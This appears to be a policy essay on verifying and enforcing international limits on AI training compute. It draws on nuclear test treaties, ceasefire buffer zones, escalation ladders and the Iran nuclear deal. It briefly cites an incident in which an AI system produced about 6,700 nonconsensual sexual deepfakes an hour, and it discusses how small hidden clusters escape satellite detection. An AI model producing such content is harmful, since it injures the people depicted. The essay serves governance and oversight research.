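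A 1% risk of a false alarm per run may still be too high. With 20 runs a year, it gives an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing the risk to 0.1% per run lowers the annual chance to 2%, but developers would then have to stay below 62% of the limit if measurement error is 20%, or 84% if it is 6%. Better measurement therefore lets developers train much closer to the limit than accepting more false alarms would.

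### Six per cent of what?

The 6% figure comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes a way to check how much of an AI company's computing goes into making AI more capable, so that governments or companies could verify a slowdown. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers or research on capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version too easily, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even when a company is under strong pressure to mislead the auditor.

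This may not apply to a single training run. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing, the error could be large compared with one run. A company with 100,000 H100s running at half their top speed performs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks. Six per cent of that is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a third of a 10^25 limit. Over a year, the error could hide nine runs of 10^25 FLOP.

The audit also counts hours of chip use, and converting those hours into FLOP raises the same arguments again about utilisation and number formats. Above all, the audit relies on the company's own logs, which a foreign government may refuse to share.

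In one way, a single run would be easier to audit. Dean and Larsen admit that research on capabilities is hard to define and has many borderline cases, whereas inspectors at a declared run would already know its purpose and would mainly have to count operations. An error of 6% therefore seems a reasonable hope for a declared run with inspectors on site. For a run that analysts can only watch from outside, even 20% may be optimistic.

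### Room to act

The measurement margin is a percentage of the limit, but the safety margin depends on how fast the whole cluster computes. Suppose governments need 30 days to notice a violation, check the evidence, demand an explanation and stop the run. In that time, 1,000 H100s at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 100,000 perform about 1.3 × 10^26. If AI became dangerous at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a limit of 7 × 10^25 would leave just enough time to stop the run on 100,000 chips. A million chips would reach 2 × 10^26 in less than five days, so no limit on total compute, however low, would give governments 30 days. They would have to restrict the size of the cluster or keep inspectors inside it.

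Nobody knows where the danger begins. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. It doesn't expect forecasters to resolve this uncertainty soon. Scaling laws don't show when dangerous abilities will appear, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same, although both are improving quickly.

MIRI therefore recommends a limit far below the most advanced models. A training run at its proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. MIRI did not think the much larger models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought they might be close. It also accepts that its limit is a gamble, because somebody might be able to build superintelligence with less than 10^24 FLOP.

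Uncertainty about where the danger begins doesn't alone justify such a low limit, because greater uncertainty can make each increase in the limit less risky. If the danger is equally likely to begin in any of four successive tenfold ranges of compute, each tenfold increase in the limit adds 25 percentage points to the risk that a legal run causes a catastrophe. If there are ten such ranges, each increase adds only 10 points.

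The argument for braking depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose raising the limit tenfold brings a benefit of 1. If the catastrophe would be a serious but recoverable accident with a harm of 5, adding 10 percentage points of risk adds an expected harm of 0.5, and the increase is worthwhile. If the harm would be 1,000, adding even 1 percentage point of risk adds an expected harm of 10, which outweighs the benefit. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone will therefore want a much wider safety margin than people who expect ordinary accidents. Knowing the threshold more precisely would help them agree only if it showed that a proposed run was clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

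The main objection to a low limit is that it gives up great benefits. MIRI concedes that setting it too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". Its proposal reduces this loss by letting people keep using existing models, including those above the limit, and by allowing some exceptions. But these measures would not replace everything that stronger general models might do.

A low limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips, but gives this too little weight in choosing its numbers. A wider safety margin can force negotiators to widen the measurement margin too. Suppose outside estimates have a 20% error near 10^26 but are typically wrong by a factor of two near 10^24. With a 1% risk of a false alarm, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 would reduce the largest safe run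 from 6.8 × 10^25 to about 2 × 10^23, a factor of about 340 rather than 100. Even then, better algorithms would gradually reduce the safety margin.

### 150 kilotons, more or less

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar measurement problem when they limited nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974, banned underground tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a real constraint. Ifft reports in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 larger tests between 1972 and 1976, and the United States at least 13.

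Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls that everyone expected verification to be difficult because even the countries doing the tests could not predict or measure the explosions precisely. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a bomb that designers expect to yield 145 kilotons but is more powerful when tested.

The Soviet side suggested an understanding about mistakes, and the two governments eventually agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about a breach. The full text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, gives no maximum size for a "slight" breach. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

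This tolerance was sensible, but it allowed only for designers misjudging a bomb's power before a test, not for seismologists misjudging it afterwards. Seismologists had to estimate the size of an explosion from shaking recorded by instruments that were often thousands of kilometres away. The same explosion shakes the ground more in some kinds of rock than in others, so the treaty required each country to share details of its test sites and the size of some past explosions. But the countries would exchange this information only when they ratified the treaty, which neither did for years, so from 1976 they observed the limit without the data they needed to check it.

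Accusations of Soviet cheating soon appeared in American newspapers, mostly through leaks. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact. According to Ifft, scientists could not refute the charges because the same data could support an estimate above or below 150 kilotons. British seismologists calculated lower yields than the Americans did because their method better accounted for the rock at the Soviet test site, which was harder than the rock in Nevada and absorbed less of the blast. After years of argument, experts accepted that the British estimates were more accurate. Ifft still did not know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States had done so by accident.

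The American mistake was a bias, which is worse than a random error because it pushes every estimate in the same direction. If a method overstates explosions by 30%, every test of 120 kilotons looks like 156, and an honest government appears to be cheating repeatedly. Estimates of compute could be biased in the same way. If American analysts assume that Chinese chips run at 50% utilisation when the real figure is 40%, their estimates will be 25% too high on average, and a training run at 80% of the limit will appear to break it about half the time.

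The two countries finally dealt with the problem by measuring explosions at close range. In 1988 each let the other's scientists monitor a test at its own site. The scientists estimated the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with new rules that allowed this method for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for those above 35. The countries could therefore measure tests starting at a third of the 150-kiloton limit.

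Governments could calibrate estimates of compute in a similar way. Each could carry out a training run of known size while the other estimated the size from satellite pictures and power use, and they could then compare results. It would be best to do this before anyone makes an accusation. The quarrel over Soviet tests damaged the treaty for years without causing a military crisis, but much less was at stake there, and with the overweight cruisers, than with superintelligence.

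### Strips of empty land

Researchers have studied buffers more systematically in ceasefires. A demilitarised zone is a strip of land that both armies agree to keep free of military forces. The Korean one is 240 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide. Bosack (2026), in *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems*, explains that a new ceasefire line seldom has fences or markers, so the two sides are likely to disagree about where it is. The distance between the armies makes that disagreement less dangerous, much as a measurement margin would for a disputed count.

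In the best-known statistical study, *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Page Fortna examined how long peace lasted after international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance of peace breaking down at each point, given that it has lasted until then. She controlled for influences including how heavy the war's losses were, how decisively one side won and how the two sides compared in strength. Demilitarised zones were among the measures that affected how long peace lasted, along with peacekeepers, guarantees from other countries and joint commissions to settle disputes.

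Bosack, citing the study, says demilitarised zones can reduce the risk of renewed fighting by 90%. If the risk without a zone were 10% a year, the chance of another war within ten years would be about 65%. Cutting the annual risk to 1% would lower that chance to about 10%.

That is a very large effect, and the zones may not account for all of it. Governments that agree to move their armies apart may already be less eager to fight. Fortna's controls are meant to address this, but they can't fully capture leaders' private intentions. There have also been few wars between states, and agreements often combine several measures.

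Closer studies of particular zones suggest a more limited benefit. Lindley (2000), in *Do Good Fences Make Good Neighbors?*, found that the buffer in Cyprus helped peacekeepers calm most of about 1,000 incidents a year, which ranged from insults to shootings. Incidents were more common where the zone was narrow, and Lindley suggested a width of three miles, beyond the range of a sniper's rifle. But buffers did little against a government that had decided to attack. He thought they help when tensions are moderate, because a small incident can then escalate even if neither side wants a war. A margin around a compute limit would similarly help with accidents and disputed counts, but it wouldn't stop a government determined to build superintelligence in secret.

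The right width also changes with technology. Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, suggest that a zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider than earlier ones because weapons have improved. Faster computing clusters would similarly require a wider safety margin. Even a wide buffer needs exact edges. The same study found that the failed Minsk agreements, meant to end earlier fighting in Ukraine, were weakened in part by not clearly defining the coordinates of their security zone.

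A buffer also has to keep both sides out. Writing for the politics website Good Authority, Fortna pointed out that the "buffer zones" in the January 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Hamas did not separate the two sides, because Israeli forces would occupy them. A compute agreement would have the same flaw if one government could use the margin for its own special projects. Entry into a compute buffer would be harder to detect, though, because a training run looks much the same from outside whether it is at 60% or 90% of the limit, while troops who enter an empty strip of land are fairly easy to see.

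### Does the buffer become the new line?

If governments publish a tolerance above the compute limit, developers could train right up to it, just as many drivers would go 9% over the speed limit if they knew the police ignored anything under 10%. Suppose inspectors' estimates have a 20% error, and governments promise to accuse a developer only if an estimate exceeds 147% of the limit. A run exactly at the limit then has a 1% chance of causing a false accusation, but a company that trains at 130% of the limit has only about a 26% chance of getting caught. With a 6% error, governments could lower the threshold for accusations to 114% with the same 1% risk, and they would catch that company about 98% of the time.

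Parties sometimes stay well below their limits instead of crowding them. Under the 1974 agreement between Israel and Syria on the Golan Heights, each side could keep up to 6,000 soldiers in the area nearest the buffer zone. Lindley reports that they typically kept about 2,000 there, and their equipment was usually at 40–60% of the permitted level. Inspections were weak, since inspectors had to ask local commanders how many soldiers they had, but both sides were so far below the limits that hardly anyone questioned their compliance. However, neither side wanted a war on the Golan, so extra troops there would have brought little benefit. AI companies have much stronger reasons to use all the compute they are allowed.

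Governments could keep the tolerance secret so that companies would not know how far over the limit they could safely go. But a company could find out by making each run slightly larger than the last, and a government that received a complaint might suspect its rival of holding it to a stricter standard. If a newspaper revealed that officials had quietly ignored breaches, their political opponents at home would also accuse them of covering up for the enemy. The United States avoided part of this problem with the test ban by publicly disclosing the understanding about mistakes to the Senate.

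It would be better to publish a statistical rule that looks at repeated runs as well as single ones. Suppose inspectors estimate the compute used in each of a company's ten runs, with an independent error of 20%. The average of the ten estimates has an error of only about 6%. Governments could set a threshold for the average that an honest company training exactly at the limit would exceed just 1% of the time. A company that trained at 120% of the limit every time would exceed it about 76% of the time. Checking each run separately, with a 1% risk of a false alarm per run, would catch the cheat about as often, but it would have an almost 10% chance of wrongly accusing the honest company at least once.

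This resembles the American promise to look for a pattern in Soviet breaches, but with numbers that both sides could check. It has the same weakness as the yield estimates, because averaging does not remove a bias. It is also too slow for a very large violation, which governments would have to challenge after one estimate.

Negotiators could give developers a reason to accept better measurement by allowing a smaller margin where inspectors have access. Companies could train up to 88% of the limit in a country that admitted inspectors, but only up to 68% in one that didn't. Companies would probably train just below these ceilings, but the risk of a false alarm would still be only 1% per run.

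The arrangement would fail if governments treated the lower ceiling as the real limit, because that would remove the margin for measurement error. A run at 68% would appear to exceed a 68% ceiling half the time. Governments should therefore request the logs when a run goes slightly over the ceiling, and make an accusation only when they have evidence of a run above the legal limit. With a 20% error, a run at 75% has about a 5% chance of appearing to break the legal limit, which justifies questioning its developer but not threatening the data centre.

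## Do stepped responses calm a crisis or feed it?

A government that asks for the logs of a suspicious training run also has to know what it will do if the answer is unconvincing or never comes. An escalation ladder sets out those responses in advance. Its supporters hope most disputes will end on a low step. But each step may give the other side something new to retaliate against, and the two governments could end up in a conflict that neither would have started in a single move.

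### Kahn's forty-four rungs

The best-known escalation ladder, set out by the American strategist Herman Kahn in *On Escalation* (1965), has 44 rungs and leads to nuclear war. The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top is "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). Six thresholds, including the first deliberate use of nuclear weapons and the first attack on an enemy's homeland, divide the rungs into seven groups.

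A few years earlier, Kahn had written as though nobody could control escalation. According to Prospect, the peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis suggested to him that leaders could manage a confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. He thought leaders faced a decision at every rung and were more likely to reach annihilation by choice than by accident.

Kahn meant his escalation ladder as an aid to thinking and warned against treating it as a template for every crisis (Georgetown Security Studies Review, 2022). Even the order of the rungs is debatable. In the passages reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a large conventional war is on rung 12 and a "peaceful" worldwide embargo is on rung 20, because an embargo continues day after day. Many governments would reverse that order. If Washington considers a chip embargo a mild step and Beijing considers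 it close to war, they will disagree about how far the crisis has escalated.

### Schelling's slope

Schelling doubted that leaders have so much control. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he compared the brink of war to a curved slope where people can't tell how far they can go before they slip. If one of two climbers roped together slips, both fall. On this view, each step raises the chance of a disaster that neither side wants, perhaps through a misread signal or a frightened officer. The side less willing to bear the risk gives way. Echevarria (2021), in *Herman Kahn and Escalation*, observes that Kahn gave deliberate policy a larger role than Schelling did.

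A simple calculation shows when each of them would be right. Suppose a dispute over a training run can pass through five steps, and the chance of setting off an uncontrolled conflict is 0.1% at the first step, then 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%. If half of the disputes that reach each step end there, the overall risk is about 1.6%, compared with 10% for going straight to the last step. But if the rival never backs down, every dispute goes through all five steps and the overall risk rises to about 14%, which is higher than the risk of going straight to the last step.

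With these numbers, the ladder is safer as long as each step ends at least one dispute in ten. That is fairly easy to achieve if most alarms are false, because an innocent government can usually settle a dispute by showing its records. It is much harder when the rival is guilty and believes the run will make it dominant. According to the Georgetown article, escalation is especially likely to continue when a side faces a threat to its existence or is losing at the current level.

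### Five steps for a suspected breach

The steps below could follow an alarm about a large training run. The deadlines for questions and inspections come from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's draft that accompanies the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other times are rough guesses.

| Step | What it reveals | Time needed | How to reverse it |
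|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the rival has an explanation that fits the evidence | 36 hours for an acknowledgement, 5 days for an explanation | Withdraw the complaint |
| Inspection | The chips, logs and code at one site | 24 hours for access after a vote, then days of checking | Inspectors leave, but can't forget any secrets they saw |
| Pause of the run | Whether the government is willing and able to stop the developer | Hours | Restart from the last saved copy |
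| Trade penalties | How much the rival will give up to continue | Weeks or months | Lift the penalties, though buyers may have found other suppliers |
| Coercion, such as sabotage | Very little | Hours to carry out, perhaps months to prepare | Repair the equipment, if nobody has been hurt |

The lower steps produce most of the information, which is a good reason to take them first. But they take time, and a suspicious run may continue in the meantime. If the explanation takes five days, the vote on an inspection one day and access another, the process takes a week. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at half their top speed would perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times a limit of 10^25.

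For large clusters, it would therefore be better to pause the run first and investigate while the chips are idle. A pause is unusually easy to reverse because developers save copies of the model as they train. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them for a week costs about $34 million. In the earlier example, monitors wrongly flagged about five of 98 compliant projects. Pausing all five for a week would cost roughly $165 million, and treaty members could compensate the developers from a common fund. Attacking even one innocent data centre would do far more damage.

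A government might raise false alarms to slow its rival. One remedy is to make the accuser pause a run of similar size until inspectors report. Each pause should also expire after, say, ten days unless the inspectors find evidence of a breach. During a pause, a cheat could still copy the half-trained model to a secret site and continue training there, so inspectors would have to check the paused site's network records as well as its power use.

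### Who decides to climb?

Under the draft, a majority of a fifteen-country council must approve each inspection. The inspected government must then open the site within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the members of the inspection team, and no country has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

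If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, demand that the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres. A government that takes such an action must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. This requirement is one of the best ideas in the draft, because a rival can't back down if it doesn't know what would satisfy the attacker.

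The top of the ladder is much less orderly than the bottom. A single government can attack without a vote, on what it considers "credible evidence", and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The draft also has members promise not to regard a measured attack under these rules as provocative or to retaliate for it. A country seems very unlikely to keep this promise after losing a data centre worth billions of dollars, particularly if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

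MAIM's responses also escalate in steps, from spying to hidden sabotage, open sabotage, physical attacks and, in the worst case, a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to each other beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. This is sensible, but it conflicts with their advice to use sabotage that leaves few traces, because a rival could mistake such sabotage for an ordinary fault.

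In MIRI's essay on MAIM, Abecassis argues that escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a small attack is enough. But small attacks may achieve little. He cites the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2009–10. He says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

### Turning down the trade

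Most ladders rely on economic pressure for the steps between inspection and attack. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The paper proposes this pressure for reaching an agreement, but it could also help enforce one. Trade suits a ladder because governments can reduce it in small steps and restore it when the other side complies.

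Trade penalties are too slow to stop a training run already under way, because the developer has its chips, so they would work mainly by making the next run harder. They are also harder to reverse than they look. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes how American chip controls accelerated China's push to make its own chips, so that when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again, it could not simply restore China's old dependence on American chips.

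China can also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that it has already withheld critical minerals and magnets from the United States. Kahn warned that responding in a different area from the original dispute can be especially escalatory if that area is vital to the other side. A dispute over training compute could lead to a magnet shortage at car factories, drawing in many people who had no stake in the training run. Negotiators could reduce this risk by listing the penalties in the treaty and limiting them at first to AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

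Salib's point about second place also matters for enforcement. A penalty that leaves the violator permanently behind gives it no reason to return to compliance. A better penalty would set a date for chip shipments to resume if inspectors are satisfied.

### Iran and the heavy water

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers shows how differently governments can respond to small and large breaches of the same agreement. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. One limit was on heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country produce plutonium for bombs. Iran could keep about 130 tonnes and was supposed to export the rest.

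In February 2016, a month after the Iran nuclear deal took effect, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had 130.9 tonnes of heavy water. In November they found 130.1 tonnes. Iran could argue that it had not broken the deal, because the text gave 130 tonnes as an estimate of its needs. The agency's head expressed concern about the second overshoot, but nobody threatened an attack. Iran sent 20 tonnes abroad about a week after the first overshoot and 11 tonnes to Oman after the second. The United States bought 32 tonnes that year, although American critics objected that this rewarded Iran for producing too much.

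The low steps worked, but under easy conditions. The overshoots were 0.7% and less than 0.1%, the extra heavy water didn't bring Iran meaningfully closer to a bomb, and all the governments involved wanted the deal to survive. Most importantly, Iran could get rid of the surplus by exporting it, which a developer that exceeds a compute cap can't do with the extra FLOP. The developer could delete the model or hand it to inspectors for safekeeping, but outsiders would never be sure that no copy remained.

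### Iran after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. A year later Iran announced it would start abandoning the limits in stages. It gave the remaining members 60 days to provide economic relief before each new step, and promised to reverse its steps if they did.

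| Date | Iran's step | What the deal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded 300 kg of enriched uranium and began enriching to about 4.5% | 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67% |
| September 2019 | Dropped limits on centrifuge research | Restricted work on advanced models |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment there until 2031 |
| January 2020 | Dropped limits on the number of centrifuges | About 5,000 enriching uranium |
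| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20% | 3.67% |
| February 2021 | Cut back inspections | Wide access for inspectors |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% | 3.67% |

Here Iran, the country breaking the limits, was the one escalating in steps, and it did so publicly to put pressure on the others. The crisis stayed fairly calm through the first few steps because other governments knew what Iran was doing and when, inspectors confirmed it, and uranium enriched to 4.5% is suitable for power stations but not for bombs.

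Coercion seems to have pushed Iran to enrich uranium to higher levels. In November 2020 assassins killed its leading nuclear scientist. Iran blamed Israel, and within days its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel again and announced two days later that it would enrich to 60%. Iran might have taken both steps eventually, but the timing suggests that a rival may not treat sabotage as a measured penalty.

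In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But the strikes also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, but can't establish how much there is now or where it is, according to *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026). That amount would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

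The strikes didn't end the conflict either. The United States and Israel began a wider war on 28 February 2026, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). In June, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that the draft would waive American sanctions but not end them permanently, which would make the relief easy to withdraw. The IAEA's chief expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

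Five months later, Murphy found that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. By 21 November the talks had stalled over the uranium stockpile, and mediators were warning of renewed conflict, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* describes how Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching to 90%.

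### Did the steps buy time or make violation normal?

The stepped responses both calmed the crisis and fed it. Almost six years passed between the first large breach and the bombing, and talks in 2021 and 2022 came close to restoring the deal. A sudden jump to 60% enrichment in the summer of 2019 might well have led to the air strikes sooner.

Iran also used the time to move closer to having enough material for a bomb. The deal had kept it about a year away, but by early 2023 a senior American defence official estimated that it would need only about 12 days. Iran's promise to reverse its steps also became less valuable as its engineers gained experience with better centrifuges, because they would keep that knowledge even if Iran shipped its uranium abroad. Similarly, a state that agrees to delete an illegal AI model will still know which training methods worked.

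Each breach made the previous one seem ordinary. When Iran enriched uranium to 4.5% in July 2019, the IAEA's board held a special meeting. In 2023, American officials were reportedly discussing an informal understanding to cap enrichment at 60%, more than sixteen times the original limit of 3.67%. The original limit still had some appeal, though. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), relaying unnamed sources of the broadcaster Al Arabiya, describes a November proposal by Qatar and Pakistan to return to it.

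Britain, France and Germany were also slow to move through the deal's dispute process, which they opened in January 2020. Its basic timetable allowed 35 days before a complaint could go to the UN Security Council, but they extended the deadline and did not bring back UN sanctions until September 2025, three months after the bombing.

The case is a poor test of how stepped responses would deal with ordinary cheating, because the United States left the agreement first. It had imposed its heaviest economic penalties while Iran was complying, so it had few steps left between complaint and force when Iran stopped. Negotiators of a compute agreement can draw the fairly firm lesson that penalties restrain a rival only while it still has something to lose by breaking the rules and something to gain by keeping them.

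### What war games can and can't show

No country has yet responded to a training run with escalating steps, so researchers have turned to simulations. Abecassis's evidence that mutual sabotage slows both sides without stopping either comes from two tabletop games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Even physical strikes did not halt AI development in any game he had seen. He describes this pattern as stable, which gives some support to the hope that limited sabotage can stay limited, but the games give no reason to expect sabotage to enforce a cap.

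RAND has run a different kind of exercise, in which participants act as the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. The more aggressive options would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. If real officials behaved the same way, they could skip the lower steps because they believed a deadline was close, even if the deadline was imaginary.

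These games can reveal options that planners had overlooked, but they provide very little evidence about how likely an outcome is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on a robot insurgency scenario, summarises just four runs. If the true chance of war in a game about sabotage were 50%, four runs would still all end without a war about 6% of the time. Researchers would need around 300 games, all without a war, to be reasonably confident that the chance was below 1%.

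More games wouldn't solve the larger problem, which is that the designers decide how much damage a cyberattack does and how quickly a project recovers. The finding that sabotage slows projects without stopping them may therefore come from the rules. The players also don't have to live with the results of their decisions or explain a damaged data centre to voters.

### Does a mild first step look weak?

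Critics of ladders fear that a rival will take a polite question as a sign that nobody intends to do more. Kahn partly shared this concern, warning in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm is "likely to get a very bad bargain". But he also complained, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009), that Americans were reluctant to use moderate force yet showed "a too-great willingness, once committed, to use extravagant and uncontrolled force". A ladder with real intermediate steps would address both faults.

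A mild first step signals weakness if irresolute governments are more likely to take it than resolute ones. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington is irresolute. With no agreed procedure, perhaps 90% of irresolute governments would begin by asking a question, but only 30% of resolute ones would. If Washington begins that way, Beijing should raise its estimate that Washington is irresolute to 75%. If the treaty requires every government to begin with a question, Beijing learns nothing about Washington's resolve from being asked one, and its estimate should stay at 50%.

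If the five-day deadline passes without consequence, the rival learns that it can ignore deadlines. The treaty should therefore make the early steps automatic, so that an unanswered question leads to an inspection without another vote. The later steps need human judgement, because an automatic attack would remove the last chance to discover a mistake.

A response ladder that resets to the lowest step after each minor breach also invites salami tactics, a series of small breaches that each draw only a mild response. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested escalation rules on ten cases and found that rules that judge each incident separately miss harm that builds up. In one case, an AI system was producing about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual deepfakes an hour. No single image would have ranked as a severe incident, but together they did. The remedy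 was to group incidents with the same cause. Under a compute treaty, five undeclared runs at one company within a year could similarly count as one serious violation, and the next response would start at a higher step.

### When the run is faster than the ladder

The Iranian nuclear crisis moved slowly enough for governments to respond in steps, with months to consider each one. Iran took more than four years to accumulate its 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal's full dispute process could last 65 days, including 30 at the Security Council. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at half speed would perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 28 times a limit of 10^25.

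MIRI's draft is much quicker, but its exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" could let a government skip the sanctions and similar measures it must otherwise try before attacking. Almost any large training run is time-sensitive, so a frightened president could order an air strike at the first alarm and still claim to have followed the treaty.

A narrower exception would depend on how a government responds to a request to pause. Suppose it has twelve hours to stop a suspicious run and show that the chips are idle. A site with 100,000 H100s would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, a fifth of the limit, which a safety margin could cover. If the government stops the run, the slower steps can begin. If it refuses, other governments have a much better reason to skip a step. A site with a million chips could use twice the limit in twelve hours, so it would need on-site inspectors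 who could order the pause themselves.

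## Can the line be moved without losing its hold?

Even if governments handled every suspected breach well, a compute cap would slowly stop working if it never changed. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of compute, so a cap that rules out dangerous systems today may allow them in a few years. Governments could lower the cap, but rivals come to trust a limit partly because it has stayed in the same place, and changing it every year would remove that reason for trust.

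### How fast a fixed limit wears out

Suppose negotiators set the cap at half the compute at which they think AI becomes dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, this twofold margin lasts log 2 / log 3 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. A hundredfold margin lasts about 4.2 years.

MIRI thinks progress has outpaced the threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 paper, but gives no newer figure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. If compute savings sped up by the same proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would now fall about eightfold a year (3^1.9 ≈ 8).

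The yearly saving from algorithms could also be larger than threefold. A threefold saving and fourfold growth in training compute together give twelvefold progress a year. Progress 90% faster than that would be about 112-fold (12^1.9). If training compute still grew only fourfold, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 28. The 112 and the 28 are both rough, because Epoch measured scores rather than savings, and the speed-up coincided with a shift towards reinforcement learning.

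| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Twofold margin lasts | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| Threefold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Eightfold | 4 months | 13 months | 2.2 years |
| 28-fold | 2.5 months | 8 months | 17 months |

The top row shows what restrictions on research might achieve. If the approved list of algorithms in MIRI's draft cut the rate to 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold margin would last more than a decade, and negotiators could leave the threshold unchanged. But inspectors can check the code in a declared run much more easily than what researchers are thinking about, and a state could withhold its best ideas until it left the treaty.

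### Lower limits are harder to police

At the threefold rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years and 4 × 10^21 after five to keep the permitted capability the same. Sixteen H100s at half speed could perform 4 × 10^21 FLOP in six days.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding hidden sites. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the limit falls, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually and the chips depend on very few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms make the memory those chips need.

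If the threshold is lowered, finding hidden sites is the first check to fail. Satellites can reliably reveal a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, but not a much smaller one. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. There are also far more places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is roughly what 100 H100s draw.

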